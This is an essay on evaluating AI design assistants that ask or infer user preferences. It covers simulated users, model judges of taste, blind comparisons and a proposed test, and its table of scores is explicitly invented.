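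The largest difference between simulated and real users may be how well they know their own wishes. A simulated user's instructions can specify its preferences. But in Peng and colleagues' trial of personalised app screens, some people who had said they preferred minimal designs chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. A test that relied on their descriptions would have marked the screens they liked as mistakes.

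Researchers are making simulated users less explicit and consistent about what they want. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, the simulated user must never state a preference. It reacts once, after the assistant's reply has shown the relevant feature, and then returns to the task. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for software requirements, includes users who make vague requests and users who change their minds, based on types found in real programming conversations. Such rules would suit a simulated potter who realizes they dislike serif headings only after seeing one.

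Someone still has to check that the simulated user imitates real people accurately. *UXBench Pro* (2026) has a simulated user take over partway through 150 real conversations and compares its behavior with what the real person did next. It reports feedback, content and style separately, because a simulated user can sound like a person without behaving like one. For design work, the comparison should also cover which page the simulated user picks, since that choice determines the assistant's score.

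### Can a model judge one person's taste?

A model that could predict people's choices between designs would make testing much cheaper. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, compared models with 2,073 people who had taken part in 29 design studies, which included 78 choices between designs, mostly of websites and apps. GPT-4.1, simulating each study's audience as a whole, picked the same favourite as the real audience in 53% of the choices, and GPT-5.2 did so in 65%. Both rates beat chance wherever there were three or more options, but the models still often picked the wrong favourite. Giving GPT-4.1 details of the audience's age, education and personality made almost no difference.

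The simulations also got the spread of opinion wrong. On a scale where 0 means everyone chose the same design and 1 means an even split, real audiences averaged 0.86. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.93 when it simulated a whole audience at once, which made the options look more evenly matched than they were. When it simulated people one at a time, the average fell to 0.28 because nearly all of them chose the same design. A test with 50 individually simulated potters might therefore amount to a test with one or two. Kuric and colleagues work partly for a company that runs design studies with real people, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the result agrees with other evidence.

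In the app screen research, language models predicted fewer than 60% of an individual designer's choices, and having GPT-5.2 first write itself a guide to the designer's taste barely helped. The image study found similar limits for a model trained on individual ratings. When two people disagreed about a pair of images, the model predicted their choices 61% of the time if its training data included their ratings and 55% of the time if the people were new. In a separate analysis of all pairs, including those people agreed on, its accuracy rose from about 66% to nearly 80% when the researchers left out pairs that a person had rated almost equally. A judge like this may be good enough to detect a clear mismatch, but it can't reliably decide which of two decent pages the potter would prefer.

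Optimising for a judge makes its errors worse. In the blind comparison of images, people liked those tuned for either of two general-purpose judges less than the untuned originals. The tuned images scored 959 and 922, compared with 1,016 for the originals.

Other people can't replace the user as judge either. In the photograph study, each participant also tried to predict five others' ratings after studying 255 of their earlier ratings and notes from their interviews. These predictions were less accurate than those of every automatic method, and their errors leaned towards the predictor's own taste. A panel of designers can check whether the text is readable, but designers disagree too often for a panel to stand in for the potter.

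### Satisfaction, acceptance and later choices

Users' immediate reactions can also mislead. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, answering questions made people more satisfied but also more willing to accept faulty recommendations. When the researchers later explained the planted faults, some participants said they had suspected a problem without identifying it. They had still accepted the faulty paragraph in 90% of those cases, nearly as often as people who had noticed nothing (92%). A potter with a vague feeling that the page is wrong may also accept it. However, the participants reported their suspicions after learning about the faults, so some may have exaggerated them.

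In a blind comparison, the user doesn't know which page came from which conversation, so the pleasure of being consulted can't influence the choice. *WebViSE* (2026), a study of website generation, is a useful template. Evaluators explored two working websites in random order, with no sign of how a model had made either, and then chose one or "No Preference". The third option matters when testing taste, because forcing indifferent people to choose adds noise. The evaluators in that study judged websites made for other people's requests, but in this test the person who made the request should choose.

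Repeating a choice later shows whether the liking lasts. In the poster experiment, women who had explained their reasons became less satisfied than those who hadn't only after taking their posters home. A tester could show the potter both pages again after two weeks, without mentioning the earlier choice.

Later edits add evidence from actual use. If the potter replaces the cream background within a month, the assistant probably guessed wrong. An unedited page is weaker evidence that it guessed right. Testers would also need to separate edits made for taste from edits that update facts, such as new opening hours.

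### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal, and nobody has run it. It sends the same vague request from three groups of people who need a small web page:

- people with a settled taste for either pale, airy pages or dark, earthy ones, about whom the assistant knows nothing
- people who would be equally happy with either
- people with a settled taste that the assistant could learn from their record, such as earlier pages they chose and kept

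The testers would sort people into groups by showing them pairs of finished pages twice, a few weeks before the test. Written descriptions wouldn't be enough. Those who choose the same style both times have a settled taste, and those who repeatedly answer "no preference" do not. Seeing the pairs could help people answer the assistant's questions later, so some participants should see them only after the test.

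Each user then asks for a page that is "clean but warm" and supplies their own text and photographs. The testers randomly assign each user to one of four policies: the assistant always asks one question in words, never asks, always shows two drafts, or follows its own policy. The same model builds all the pages, so differences in the results come from the policy. The assistant privately records its confidence before delivering each page. Users can ask for corrections. Afterwards, each user makes the blind comparison and repeats it two weeks later.

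The table shows what the results might look like, using invented numbers. Quality is 1 if the user ends up with a page they like best and 0 otherwise. As in the worked example, the penalty is 0.05 for a question, 0.10 for a pair of drafts and 0.30 for a correction. Among people with a settled taste and no record, the first page is wrong for 40% without a question or drafts, 25% after a question and 5% after drafts. A record alone reduces the share of wrong pages to 5%, and neither a question nor drafts reduce it further. Users correct 70% of wrong pages. Under its own policy, the assistant asks 30% of the people without a record but 60% of those with one.

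| Policy (invented scores) | Settled taste, no record | No preference | Record answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Always ask | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Always show two drafts | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| The assistant's own policy | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For example, when the assistant never asks people in the first group, 28% of them request a correction and 12% keep the wrong page. Their average score is 0.88 − 0.28 × 0.30, or about 0.80.

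For people with a record, the assistant's regret is 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03. It should have read the record instead of asking. We could not detect this fault from the overall share of people it questions, which is 40% if the groups are the same size.

The other two groups, people with a settled taste and people who are indifferent, are harder to score because their requests look identical. The assistant can't tell them apart unless it first asks whether they have a look in mind, so it should be compared with the best single policy for both groups together. If the groups are the same size, never asking is best, with an average of 0.90, and the assistant's regret is less than 0.01. If three quarters of these people have a settled taste, showing two drafts is best, with an average of 0.88, and the assistant's regret rises to 0.03. The testers therefore need to estimate how common indifference is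 among real users, and publish the scores for each group so that others can apply a different estimate.

The test would need many people if the differences are small. A tester needs about 1,200 independent comparisons for the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a fit of 54%, as in the image study, from 50%. The potter's two pages differ more than those images did, so fewer comparisons might be enough. Before recruiting people, testers could run the procedure with simulated users to catch obvious faults, such as an assistant that ignores the record.
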